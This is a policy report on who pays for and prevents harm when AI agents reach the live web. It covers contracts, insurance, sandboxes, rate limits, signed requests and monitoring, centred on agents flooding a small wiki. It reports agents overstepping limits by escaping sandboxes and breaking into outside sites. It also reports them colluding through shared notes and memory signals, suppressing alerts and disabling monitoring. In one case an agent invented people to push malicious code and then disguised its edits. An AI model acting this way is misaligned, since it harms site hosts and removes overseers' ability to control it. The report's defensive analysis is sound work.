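An AI system can't itself enter into a contract, as Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) points out, but its operator is probably bound if the agent clicks "I agree". According to Dickinson Wright, nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract for its user even if no human reviewed the contract.

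Many sites only link to their terms at the bottom of the page. American courts usually enforce such terms only if the visitor knew about them or could hardly have missed them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio used a program to query a database of website owners every day. Each answer came with terms that forbade using the data for mass marketing, and Verio argued that it saw the terms only after receiving the data.

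The court compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand and notices the price only after biting into it. That person has an excuse on the first day, but not after coming back every day for more. Verio admitted it knew the terms, so the court held it to them.

A host would have to show that someone working for the agent's operator knew the terms, or persuade a court that the agent reading them was enough. The agents on DseWiki saved edits by fetching web addresses, so they may never have opened a page that displayed any terms. But OpenAI's staff were looking at the wiki from 21 June. If the pages they saw had carried terms about automated editing, the owners could have argued more strongly that the terms covered the July edits.

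Some companies have begun to write terms for agents. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes JPMorgan's rule that agents must answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. PromptArmor, which sells security software, objects that no language model can guarantee this. JPMorgan also holds users responsible if an agent "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". That clause would help a wiki more, because an agent's operator couldn't defend themselves by saying they never ordered the action. But visitors to an open wiki often don't create an account or accept terms, as the bank's customers do.

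A host can also set a price in advance. The social network X charges $15,000 per million posts to anyone who views more than a million in a day. American courts often enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss rather than a punishment. If DseWiki had charged ten cents for each unapproved automated edit, its 17,000 edits would have cost OpenAI 1,700 euros, close to our 1,500-euro estimate for the moderator's time. The owners wouldn't have to prove what an unpaid hour is worth, but they would still have to prove that OpenAI was bound by the terms.

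A direct contract with a developer can leave a host worse off. In November OpenAI launched Business Hub, which shows businesses how their websites appear in ChatGPT. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, lawyers thought businesses that signed up might give up claims over website content dating from before they joined. OpenAI said it hadn't intended this, and narrowed the terms within hours of Digiday's first inquiry. The lawyers were mainly worried about copyright, but a host with a complaint about agents also has reason to check what it would give up.

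### Clauses that would protect outsiders

An evaluator and a developer could agree on a written scope for any test on the live internet, listing the sites an agent may reach and what it may change there. Security testing companies already work this way. The evaluator has good reason to sign, because the document makes it possible to check whether the evaluator followed its instructions. The developer gains some protection against experiments the evaluator might improvise.

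The host must also agree to the scope. In 2019 police in Iowa arrested two security testers inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building, but the county, which owned it, hadn't agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An evaluator who tests on someone else's wiki with only a developer's permission would be in a similar position.

An indemnity is a promise to cover what another party has to pay. Customers and small evaluators have the strongest reason to ask developers for one against claims by hosts. In 2023, when businesses worried that AI output might infringe copyright, Microsoft and then OpenAI made a similar promise to defend their customers against infringement claims. A developer might do the same for intrusions if the customer had kept to agreed limits on the agent's access.

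An indemnity normally pays only what a court awards or the parties agree to in a settlement, so if volunteers' cleanup time has no legal value, the host gets nothing for it. A host would do better with a promise to pay for cleanup at a fixed hourly rate, whether or not the developer is legally liable.

The host would also need the right to enforce that promise. Since 1999, English law has let an outsider enforce a contract term if the contract says they may. California's courts look at whether benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the contract. Neither a developer nor an evaluator gains much directly by giving strangers a right to sue, so someone else will probably have to insist on it. A public institute that tests models could insist, since the websites at risk belong to the public it serves. Capping the total payment would make the clause easier for a developer to accept.

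These promises are hard to use without records. For certain models, Anthropic may keep customers' inputs and outputs for safety reviews, even if it had agreed not to store their data. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* suggests that logging incidents could be part of the good industry practice that British customers often demand from suppliers. Developers also have a reason to agree to logging, because records can show that an agent wasn't theirs. Customers will worry about confidential information, so a host should receive only the entries about its site.

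The records also have to be kept long enough for someone to discover a problem. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI did not discover its agents' June visits to Australian government sites until mid-August, and told the agencies in September. If the records had been kept for only thirty days, they would have been deleted before OpenAI discovered the visits.

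Paid access is the easiest of these arrangements to sell. Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2021, offers heavy users fast and reliable delivery of content that anyone may reuse for free. Google became a customer in 2022. Developers now have a further reason to pay, because agents trained on stored web pages need complete and recent copies. The Foundation gets money for its servers and more orderly traffic, but a dormant wiki like DseWiki has little to sell. Buying data also doesn't give a company permission to edit, which on Wikipedia requires the volunteers' approval.

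### What insurers would pay for

A host's own insurance could pay without anyone first proving who was at fault. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access, malicious code and denial-of-service attacks, whether a person or a program carries them out. A company like Hugging Face could claim for lost business and the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data. Insurers now widely exclude state-sponsored attacks, but few have added AI exclusions to cyber policies.

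An open wiki fits such a policy less well. An insurer could argue that editing a page that anyone may edit isn't unauthorised access, and that ordinary queries aren't an attack, even in excessive numbers. A volunteer site has no income to lose, and an insurer is more likely to pay a contractor's invoice than a moderator's unpaid time.

The operator's insurance has different gaps. Its cyber policy mainly covers incidents on its own systems. Errors and omissions insurance covers professional mistakes, but Stewarts notes that the claimant generally has to allege that the operator failed to do something reasonably expected of it. Showing that an agent "went rogue" is unlikely to be enough. General liability insurance covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. But the standard American wording doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property, so altered wiki pages probably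 wouldn't count as damaged property.

Insurers have also started to exclude AI from liability policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion that applies to any use, development or deployment of AI. Stewarts warns policyholders about exclusions that apply when AI plays any part in causing a loss. If an employee overloads a wiki with an ordinary program that an AI model helped to write, such an exclusion might leave the employer without cover.

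Many policies also exclude intentional acts. An agent's attack can look deliberate, but Stewarts argues that intent is a state of a human mind, and that insurers shouldn't attribute the agent's conduct to the company. A developer could, without contradicting itself, accept responsibility to a host for the harm and tell its insurer that nobody intended it. It would be harder to deny intent once employees have seen what the agents are doing and let them continue.

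The amount an insurer pays may depend on how it counts events. Suppose a developer's policy has a deductible, the part of each loss it must pay itself, of 10,000 euros per event. If a run floods a hundred wikis and the developer owes each one 1,500 euros, it owes 150,000 euros in total. The insurer pays 140,000 if the run counts as one event, but nothing if each wiki counts as a separate event. For large losses, counting separately can help the developer. If the policy has a limit of 3 million euros per event and three break-ins cost 2 million each, the insurer would pay at most 3 million if they count as one event and 5.97 million if they count as three.

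Insurers could use their contracts to make developers more careful, for example by covering tests on the live internet only if the developer has a written scope and keeps records. This would work better for break-ins than for small nuisances. If every wiki's loss is below the deductible, the insurer never pays a claim and has little reason to raise the premium.

### Credits, funds and deposits

After its agents entered Australian government sites, OpenAI offered the country credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund, according to Zahn. It also offered a taskforce, which should present its recommendations before the end of 2026. If the credits are for OpenAI's services, an agency with a security team might use them to find weaknesses in its own systems, but they would be close to useless to DseWiki's moderator. They also don't repay the staff who investigated, and they probably cost OpenAI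 less than their face value.

A compensation fund financed by developers could pay hosts that can't find out whose agent damaged their service. British motor insurers jointly finance a similar fund, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. Careful developers would object to paying for careless ones, so each company's contribution should rise with the number of incidents traced to it.

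Deposits give an operator a more direct reason to be careful. American coal companies must post a bond before digging and get it back once they have restored the land. A developer could likewise deposit money before connecting agents to the live web. In the earlier example of 10,000 wikis, a run caused ten floods on average, at 1,500 euros each. A 15,000-euro deposit would cover the average, but about four runs in ten would cost more. A 22,500-euro deposit, enough for fifteen floods, would cover about 95% of runs if the floods were independent. Agents that copy one another would make very bad runs more common, so the deposit would have to be larger. An operator that hides its identity would never pay a deposit, and a fund would still have to compensate its victims.

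### A claim for thirty hours

Suppose DseWiki has no insurance and its moderator asks for 1,500 euros for thirty hours of work. OpenAI's insurer has no contract with the moderator and would normally pay only if OpenAI were liable. The claim is also likely to be below OpenAI's deductible. In practice, the moderator would have to ask OpenAI itself.

The evidence is good for such a small claim. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own, and any surviving record of when the moderator deleted pages would help show how long each evening's work took. But a lawyer charging 300 euros an hour would use up the claim in five hours. OpenAI would therefore need to offer a simple form and a fixed hourly rate, and accept reasonable estimates.

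OpenAI could easily afford to pay such claims. Zahn reports that it spends more than half a million dollars a day searching its records for other incidents, and one day of that spending would pay about 300 claims. The money should go to the moderator, who did the work, while Leitner could claim separately for any extra server costs. OpenAI might ask them to give up the right to sue in return. This could be a fair trade, since a lawsuit would probably bring them little, as long as they gave up only claims about edits OpenAI had disclosed to them.

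## Technical limits on what agents can change

Paying DseWiki's moderator for thirty hours of work would compensate them only after they had lost their evenings to it. Technical limits could have spared them most of that work. OpenAI had a read-only restriction in place, but it failed. eSecurity Planet concludes that companies can't treat nominally read-only access as a complete security boundary. Stronger limits exist, though most make an agent's training or testing slower or less realistic.

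### A stored copy of the web

A developer can save web pages in advance and answer every request from an agent's browser with the saved copies. The agent can search, click and try to edit, but nothing it does reaches the original sites. OpenAI's replacement for the live web works this way. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026) reports that the replacement also includes simulated versions of the internet. Unlike a saved page, a simulated site can respond when an agent submits a form.

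Stored pages also greatly reduce traffic to hosts. A thousand agents that each read the same thirty pages would send 30,000 requests to a live site, but the developer needs only 30 requests to copy those pages.

The main drawback of a saved copy of the web is lost realism. Saved pages go out of date, and OpenAI concedes that a live connection is useful for teaching models to browse, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. Gaps in the copy are a less obvious problem. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on linked files the agent couldn't open. The company hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to finish it and tried to reach the internet through the company's package server. Any copy of the web will have gaps like this, so a developer should check before a run that the copy contains what each task needs.

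The copy also has to be a stored one, so that agents' requests don't reach the live site. OpenAI already had a service called WebCache in May, but despite its name it could fetch live pages, and on 26 May some agents used it to write to Hugging Face. A relay like this lets the developer filter requests, but any request the filter wrongly allows still reaches the host.

Some tests lose more than training does when agents are cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left the internet on during hacking tests so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Nobody can save copies of every tool an agent might look for. But leaving the internet on put outsiders at risk. Anthropic says that in one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

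### No connection unless someone has approved it

A firewall can block a list of forbidden sites, or it can block everything except a list of approved ones. An approved list would have blocked DseWiki unless someone had added it, whereas a forbidden list would have required someone at OpenAI to think of the site before the agents reached it.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restricted its research machines to a short list of approved destinations. It put independent network controls around each sandbox and around the whole cluster, so an agent has to get past both layers. If each layer failed once in 100 attempts and the failures were independent, both would fail in one attempt out of 10,000. But the failures often won't be independent, because the same engineer may misunderstand both layers, or both may allow access to the same approved service.

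Blocking by default also fails if someone configures it wrongly. Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, meant to keep its agents off the internet but gave them access by mistake. On 20 September, a model found a way out of OpenAI's own offline environment through a misconfiguration, and OpenAI paused frontier training for the rest of the month.

OpenAI then had its strongest hacking models attack the environment. OpenAI said, as quoted by ETV Bharat, that the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. They may have found routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect, and OpenAI's longer post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, has a heading about "novel paths to the internet". Still, it is much better for the developer's own agents to find such a path than for a host to find it.

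These measures have slowed research. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" from stopping every run of its frontier models that could execute code or use the internet, then working through the runs one by one. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that he wasn't sure the safety benefits justified the cost to a company acting alone. Much of that benefit, however, goes to hosts.

### Approval for write actions

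An agent that books restaurant tables has to write to live sites. A developer can require a person or a second model to approve each write action before the agent takes it. In OpenAI's Codex, a second model can review commands that need extra permissions, and it either blocks a risky command or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it tested. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the attack it used for the test.

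Human approval is slow. The agents on DseWiki made about 13,000 edits in their busiest week. A person who spent thirty seconds on each would have needed about 108 hours, and would probably have stopped reading carefully long before the end. Approval works better when writes are rare, so the developer should remove unnecessary ones first.

Agents also sometimes fail to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that an early web-browsing agent asked in 92% of risky cases on average. More importantly for hosts, a customer who clicks "yes" approves the action only on their own behalf. The approval step should therefore also check whether the host accepts automated writing, for example against a list of sites that have agreed to it.

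### A request budget for each site

Suppose a small site can spare two requests a second for automated visitors, and a developer limits each agent to one request every ten seconds. Twenty agents would use all of that capacity, and a thousand would send 100 requests a second, fifty times what the site can spare.

*n* agents that each send *r* requests a second are safe only if *n* × *r* ≤ *T*, where *T* is the number of requests per second the site can spare. The developer could make *r* small enough for a thousand agents, but each would then have to wait 500 seconds between requests. An agent would need about four hours to read thirty pages, even if no other agent was using the site.

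A shared rate limit avoids this. Every request passes through one gateway, which counts requests to each site and holds back any that would push the agents' combined rate above two a second. A lone agent can then read its thirty pages in fifteen seconds. A thousand agents that need thirty different pages each will take about four hours, a delay needed to avoid overloading the site. If they all need the same thirty pages, the gateway can fetch them once and hand out copies.

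Limits on writing also need to apply to the site as a whole. The agents on DseWiki averaged fewer than five edits per name, so a limit of ten edits per agent might have stopped very few of them, while a limit of ten edits for the whole site would have ended the episode on its first busy day.

Request counts are only a rough guide to load, so for services like the Wikidata Query Service the gateway should count seconds of server time instead. The host still needs its own limit, since one developer's gateway can't track usage by other companies' agents.

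### Keeping agents apart

Keeping agents separate stops them from passing on answers and, more importantly, ways around restrictions. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 finds a way onto the internet. The developer may end up with thousands of escaped agents if they share a message board, but only one if they can't communicate.

OpenAI says that it meant to isolate agents from one another in most training and testing, but that some runs let them delegate work to other agents. The agents also shared a package server and one set of credentials for it, and in May they began leaving each other notes there. OpenAI has since removed the shared credentials from new runs and limited communication to authorised agents.

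Completely separating agents takes more computing power, because each agent needs its own copy of services instead of sharing them, and a developer can't train agents to work together if they never interact. Complete separation is also hard to achieve on shared machines. Engadget reports that OpenAI's red-teaming agents found they could signal to one another through a processor's memory, and that the company responded by adding checks for attempted collaboration.

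Changing the task can help while requiring almost no effort. If each wiki agent had received different questions, the other agents' answers would have been much less useful to it.

Separation does nothing about the load on a host, however, so developers need shared budgets as well.

### Teaching agents to avoid side effects

All these measures restrict what an agent can do. Researchers have also tried to train agents not to cause side effects in the first place. An influential early method comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They proposed penalising an agent for any action that changes how well it could pursue other goals, even goals nobody has given it. The agent's reward becomes:

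*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*s* is the current situation, *a* is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. *R* is the ordinary reward for the task, and *R*′ is the reward after the penalty. Each *i* is one of the other goals. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Σᵢ adds up over all these goals, and dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty on a sensible scale. *λ* sets how much side effects matter.

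Suppose an agent needs somewhere to keep a note. It earns a reward of 1 for overwriting a wiki article, or 0.9 for using its own file, which is slightly slower. If it did nothing, it could score 10 on each of two other goals, displaying the original article and looking up a statistic. Overwriting the article cuts the first score to 4 and leaves the second at 10, so the penalty is *λ* × 6/20, or 0.3*λ*. Using its own file changes neither score, so it has no penalty.

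With *λ* = 1, overwriting the article is worth 0.7 and using the file is worth 0.9, so the agent uses the file. With *λ* = 0.2, overwriting is worth 0.94, so the agent overwrites the article and ruins it. The agent's choice changes at *λ* = 1/3.

The method worked well in small grid worlds, where a program can calculate every *Q*. Randomly generated goals were enough because an irreversible act tends to interfere with many goals at once, so the agent didn't need to know what people cared about. The penalty also applies when an action increases what the agent could achieve, so it would discourage stealing passwords as well as breaking things.

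The penalty would have protected DseWiki much less. An agent that overwrites an article can restore it from the wiki's history almost immediately, so its score for displaying the original might fall only from 10 to 9.9, which would make the penalty 0.005*λ*. The formula measures only what the agent could do afterwards, so it omits any work the host has to do. When a thousand agents each add a page, each page changes very little, so each agent's penalty would also be small.

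The method is now mainly of historical interest. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied it to a larger game with some success in a follow-up the same year, but nobody can list the states of the web or calculate what would have happened there if an agent had done nothing.

Work on language-model agents has relied on tests and examples instead. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, Ruan, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) used one language model to simulate the tools that another was using, so they could watch an agent delete files or send money without real loss. Even the safest agent they tested made a risky mistake in 23.9% of cases, though the cases were designed to be tricky.

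In *ST-WebAgentBench*, Levy, Wiesel, Marreed and colleagues (2024) gave web agents tasks along with policies, such as asking before deleting anything. When a task counted as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a policy, the agents' success rate fell by more than a third. An agent's ordinary score can therefore greatly overstate how ready it is for other people's websites.

In 2026 OpenAI said it was adding training data against actions that may harm outsiders, and making more use of graders that mark down misaligned behaviour. It hasn't shown how well this works. It does report that instructions make a large difference. With the prompt and software that customers get in Codex, its models' tendency to break into systems outside the test could fall by more than 99%. If 20% of agents had done so before, the number in a run of 10,000 would drop from 2,000 to fewer than 20,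 which would still be a problem for the owners of those systems. The experiment covered hacking tests, so it provides little evidence about unwanted edits.

### Telling a host who is visiting

Stored pages can't limit what agents change when customers send them to live sites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly describes sandboxes for research, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment for released models. Site hosts also need a way to recognise these agents, as the Wikimedia Foundation has demanded.

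The oldest method is the user-agent string, a line of text in which a program names itself. Anyone can copy the line, so a host learns only what the program claims to be. A host can check some claims against a company's published IP addresses, as the collusion.wiki researchers did for OpenAI's page-fetching tool, but not when the requests come from rented machines.

Robots.txt passes information the other way, from the host to the program. Under the standard, RFC 9309, a crawler fetches the file, finds the group of rules for its own name or the general group, and follows the most specific rule that matches the page it wants. If the file doesn't exist, the crawler may fetch anything. If the server fails to answer because of an error, the crawler must assume the whole site is off limits, which gives an overloaded host some relief from programs that comply. But the standard has no rule about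 how many requests a second a site can take, and the host learns only that something fetched the file.

Bots follow robots.txt inconsistently. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock, Luo and colleagues (2025) changed the rules on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. The bots complied less often when the rules were stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) found that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in late 2024. TollBit benefits from alarming numbers because it sells publishers tools for charging bots, but the university study also found noncompliance.

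Both studies are mostly about crawlers, and companies often don't apply the same rules to agents. According to Google's documentation, programs that fetch a page at a user's request generally ignore robots.txt. This is arguably justified when there is a user, since a person with an ordinary browser doesn't consult the file either, but a training run has no user. Transluce told Huamani and Burke that the agents it traced on government sites were "sometimes violating explicit usage policies", though it didn't say how often.

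Signed requests make a visitor's identity much harder to fake. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, identification works like this:

1. The operator creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. For each request, the operator's software uses the private key to sign a few details, including the site's name and an expiry time, and says where to find the public key.
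3. The host's software fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the host knows that the request came from someone with the operator's private key. It can then allow, slow down or refuse the request.

The signature's expiry time limits how long someone could reuse a copied request. The host can't tell from a valid signature what the agent is trying to do, which customer sent it, or whether it will behave well.

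OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Cloudflare and Amazon can check signatures for the websites they protect. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined thirty prominent agents and found that most don't tell outsiders by default that they are AI. Operators have a reason not to disclose this, because a host can easily block an agent that identifies itself. Perplexity knew this when it sent its Assistant to Amazon.

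Signing ChatGPT's requests also wouldn't have helped DseWiki, because its visitors came from an internal run. Developers should therefore sign traffic from training and testing too, if any of it still reaches the live web. The gateway should sign the requests so that the agent never holds the key.

A few large companies could end up deciding which programs may use the web. If most sites let Cloudflare choose which signatures to trust, a student with a small research bot may have more trouble getting access than OpenAI. Hosts can reduce this risk by accepting any valid signature for reading and applying stricter rules only to writing.

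*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, linked to information such as who is responsible for it and whether it has caused incidents before. A host could then report a particular agent, and the developer could look up what it had been doing. A host would learn far more from this than from a company's signature, but the identifier could also reveal what a customer does across many sites. Letting only the operator connect an identifier to a customer would protect most of the customer's privacy.

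When one operator runs many agents, the host also needs an identifier that they all share, so that it can limit or block them together.

### What hosts can do themselves

When agents don't identify themselves, hosts have to rely on their own defences. These tend to cause little trouble on a quiet site but a lot on a busy one, where more people get caught up in them.

The simplest technical limit is a rate limit. If a host sets one for each internet address, it may block a school whose pupils share an address, while agents on many machines stay under the limit. A limit for the whole site works better against large numbers of agents. If DseWiki had accepted only ten edits a day in total, the agents could have saved at most 400 edits in their forty days instead of 17,000. A limit like that would be unworkable on Wikipedia, because agents could use up the day's edits and lock everybody else out.

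A host can also block edits from cloud providers' addresses while still allowing page views. Since 98.5% of the edits on DseWiki came from Azure, only about 255 would have got through. People who reach the web through rented servers, often for privacy, would have to ask for an exception to edit.

An edit filter checks each edit before the wiki saves it. Administrators write the rules, such as one against new pages that contain little except links. When an edit breaks a rule, the software warns the editor or rejects the edit. If a filter stopped 95% of agents' edits and wrongly rejected 1% of people's, DseWiki would have received 850 agent edits. It gets about two human edits a year, so the filter would wrongly reject one about once every fifty years. On a site with 10,000 human edits a day, the filter would wrongly reject a hundred a day, and some of those editors wouldn't come back.

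Hosts can require new editors to create an account, or approve each new editor by hand. Hill and Shaw (2021), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that suddenly made people log in to edit. The change kept out much of the vandalism and other poor work, but most of the edits it prevented were good. Approval by hand would probably deter even more people, since they would have to wait for a volunteer. RubyGems went further and stopped all new sign-ups.

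Holding edits back until someone has checked them seems to do less damage. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion, Hill and Greenstadt, 2022) examined 17 language editions of Wikipedia that use such a system. The system was very effective at keeping bad edits from readers, and its effects on the number and quality of contributions were moderate at most. But someone still has to check the held edits, which would have been too much work for DseWiki's moderator in June.

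The best defence for a wiki like DseWiki may be read-only mode, in which the server refuses every change until the owner turns editing back on. So few people edited DseWiki that the owner could have asked them to email their corrections. A busier wiki can use read-only mode only in an emergency, because it stops all the volunteers from working. Read-only mode also doesn't directly limit reading, though it would probably have reduced reading on DseWiki, since the agents kept coming back to see what other agents had written.

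## Who should monitor agents on the open internet

Read-only mode would have protected DseWiki only once its owner had noticed the agents. Developers' own restrictions can fail too, through a misconfiguration or a flaw that nobody knew about, so someone has to watch what agents do while they run. Three tests help to decide who should have that duty:

1. Who can see what the agents are doing?
2. Who can stop them?
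3. Who can do this most cheaply?

The third test comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose a railway's sparks set fire to a farmer's wheat. If a spark guard costs the railway 50 euros and leaving a strip of land unplanted costs the farmer 500, the railway should pay for the fire, because it will then buy the guard. If the costs were reversed, the farmer would be the cheapest cost avoider, even though the sparks came from the railway.

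### Where the tests disagree

A developer that runs its own agents does well on all three tests. It has the agents' commands and working notes, it can stop thousands of agents at once, and one monitoring system protects every host they might visit. But it can't easily see whether a distant server has slowed down or a volunteer has spent an evening dealing with the effects.

An outside evaluator is in a similar position if it runs the agents on its own machines. The developer can usually still cut off the model, so either of them can stop the run, but each may assume that the other is watching it.

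A cloud provider can switch off the machines that agents run on but knows little about what they are doing. Web traffic is usually encrypted, so a provider may see that a rented machine is contacting a wiki but not what it writes there. Closer inspection would be expensive and intrusive.

The host may be the first to see the effects, as DseWiki's moderator apparently was. A host can block agents from its own site but can't end the run.

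Calabresi's test, like Hand's, has to cover every site the agents might reach, because nobody knew in advance which wiki they would choose. On that comparison, the developer can prevent the harm with less effort than the hosts. Applied to DseWiki alone, the test seems to give the duty to the host. If switching a dormant wiki to read-only mode takes five minutes, DseWiki's owner could have stopped the flood with far less effort than OpenAI would have needed to build a monitoring system. But protecting 10,000 wikis this way would take more than 800 hours and close all of them to public editing, mostly for nothing.

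Outside researchers rank last on all three tests. The four who investigated DseWiki found the edits almost two months after the agents had stopped. However, the tests leave out motive. A developer that finds an incident may face lawsuits and bad publicity, so it has a reason not to look very hard. Outsiders lack that reason, so they are useful for checking the developer's monitoring, even though they can't replace it.

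### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board on the company's package server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. The responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym. They found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

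OpenAI took the activity for part of a hacking test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), which relays NBC's account of California's lawsuit. The mistake is understandable because such a test is meant to produce hacking, but two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face.

Stopping the June run might not have prevented that, because the agents found a new way out after OpenAI rebuilt the server in July. But it would at least have given the company a reason to find out why agents were talking to each other. On 27 June, the responders saw the sign, investigated it and misjudged it, which doesn't quite fit the California Attorney General's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of trouble.

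The alarm came one day after visits to DseWiki from addresses linked to OpenAI peaked. Some of the company's staff were apparently reading a message board that agents had made out of a wiki, while others were looking at one that agents had made out of a package server. Together, the boards suggested that agents tended to do this, though either one alone might have seemed like an isolated case. OpenAI hasn't said whether the two groups spoke to each other.

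OpenAI already had a policy that should have helped. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had rated GPT-5.6 "High" risk for hacking ability, a rating that calls for protection against unpredictable or deceptive behaviour when staff use a model heavily for research. Some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented this protection.

Since the attack, OpenAI has been extending a system in which AI models read agents' working notes and actions. The company wants the system to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In the busiest week on DseWiki, an hour's delay would have allowed about 77 edits.

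That estimate assumes the system would have treated a wiki edit as serious. OpenAI pages its staff around the clock only for the most severe alerts, such as breaches of a critical security boundary, and it regarded the wiki episode as misalignment rather than a security incident. The new rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June either, because the run would still have continued if "it's part of the test" counted as a reason to call the alert a false alarm. Staff should have to show that the agent's action was within limits set before the test.

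According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the attack and knew what to look for. The Associated Press also reports that, according to California, OpenAI said in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The monitor therefore has to run somewhere the agents can't reach.

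### Watching now or searching later

AI models have to do most of the reading when agents are monitored, whether during a run or afterwards, because people can't read everything. In a letter to OpenAI, the State Attorneys General (2026) quote a description of tests that produce so much data that "employees sometimes struggle to keep up".

Reviewing what agents did after the fact has been expensive. By early August, OpenAI had spent 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI processor) reviewing the Hugging Face attack alone. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this computing time was worth between $4 million and $15 million.

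The wider review covers about 50 petabytes of records. After a broad search, AI models go through the results three times before human investigators examine each case. Zahn reports that the review uses about 7,000 processors and costs over half a million dollars a day. CNA notes that OpenAI expects the work to take months, and three months at that rate would cost about $45 million.

OpenAI hasn't published the cost of monitoring the same runs live. We can still compare the two approaches, because a model that reads a record costs about the same whether it reads it today or in three months. Let *R* be the cost of reading all the records of a set of runs once. Live monitoring costs *R*. Searching later costs *kR*, where *k* allows for repeated passes, but the developer pays this only if something goes wrong, with probability *p*. Let *H* be the harm that live monitoring prevents. Live monitoring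 is worth its cost if:

*R* < *pkR* + *H*

Suppose reading everything once costs $10 million (*R*), and the developer has a 50% chance of needing a later search that would cost $15 million. The expected cost of searching later is $7.5 million, so live monitoring, at $10 million, has to prevent at least $2.5 million of harm to be worthwhile. It would do so if it saved 100 organisations $25,000 each in investigation costs. But those savings would go to the organisations, and a developer that counts only its own costs would expect to save $2.5 million by waiting. This is a good reason to make live monitoring a duty.

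The formula leaves out the interruptions to research caused by false alarms, and the advantage of hindsight. OpenAI says it has become better at finding this behaviour since learning what it looks like, so live monitoring will miss things that a later search can find. But a later search can't stop behaviour that has already happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), OpenAI's agents got into a New South Wales government site in June, and the company discovered this on 29 September.

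### 122 runs with the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes 122 hacking tests of seven models, which had internet access and had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

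These percentages are a poor guide to what agents would do elsewhere. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity, and later agents reused accounts an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

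The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July a general security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. AISI could have stopped the agents just as quickly on 25 July, but it had no system for monitoring the test live. If the agent hadn't used Tor, it might have continued for much longer.

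AISI says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had a recent warning, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack four days before the first of these actions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentions a second testing organisation that disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI, and says that models sometimes compromised outside systems.

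### Irregular and the accidental connection

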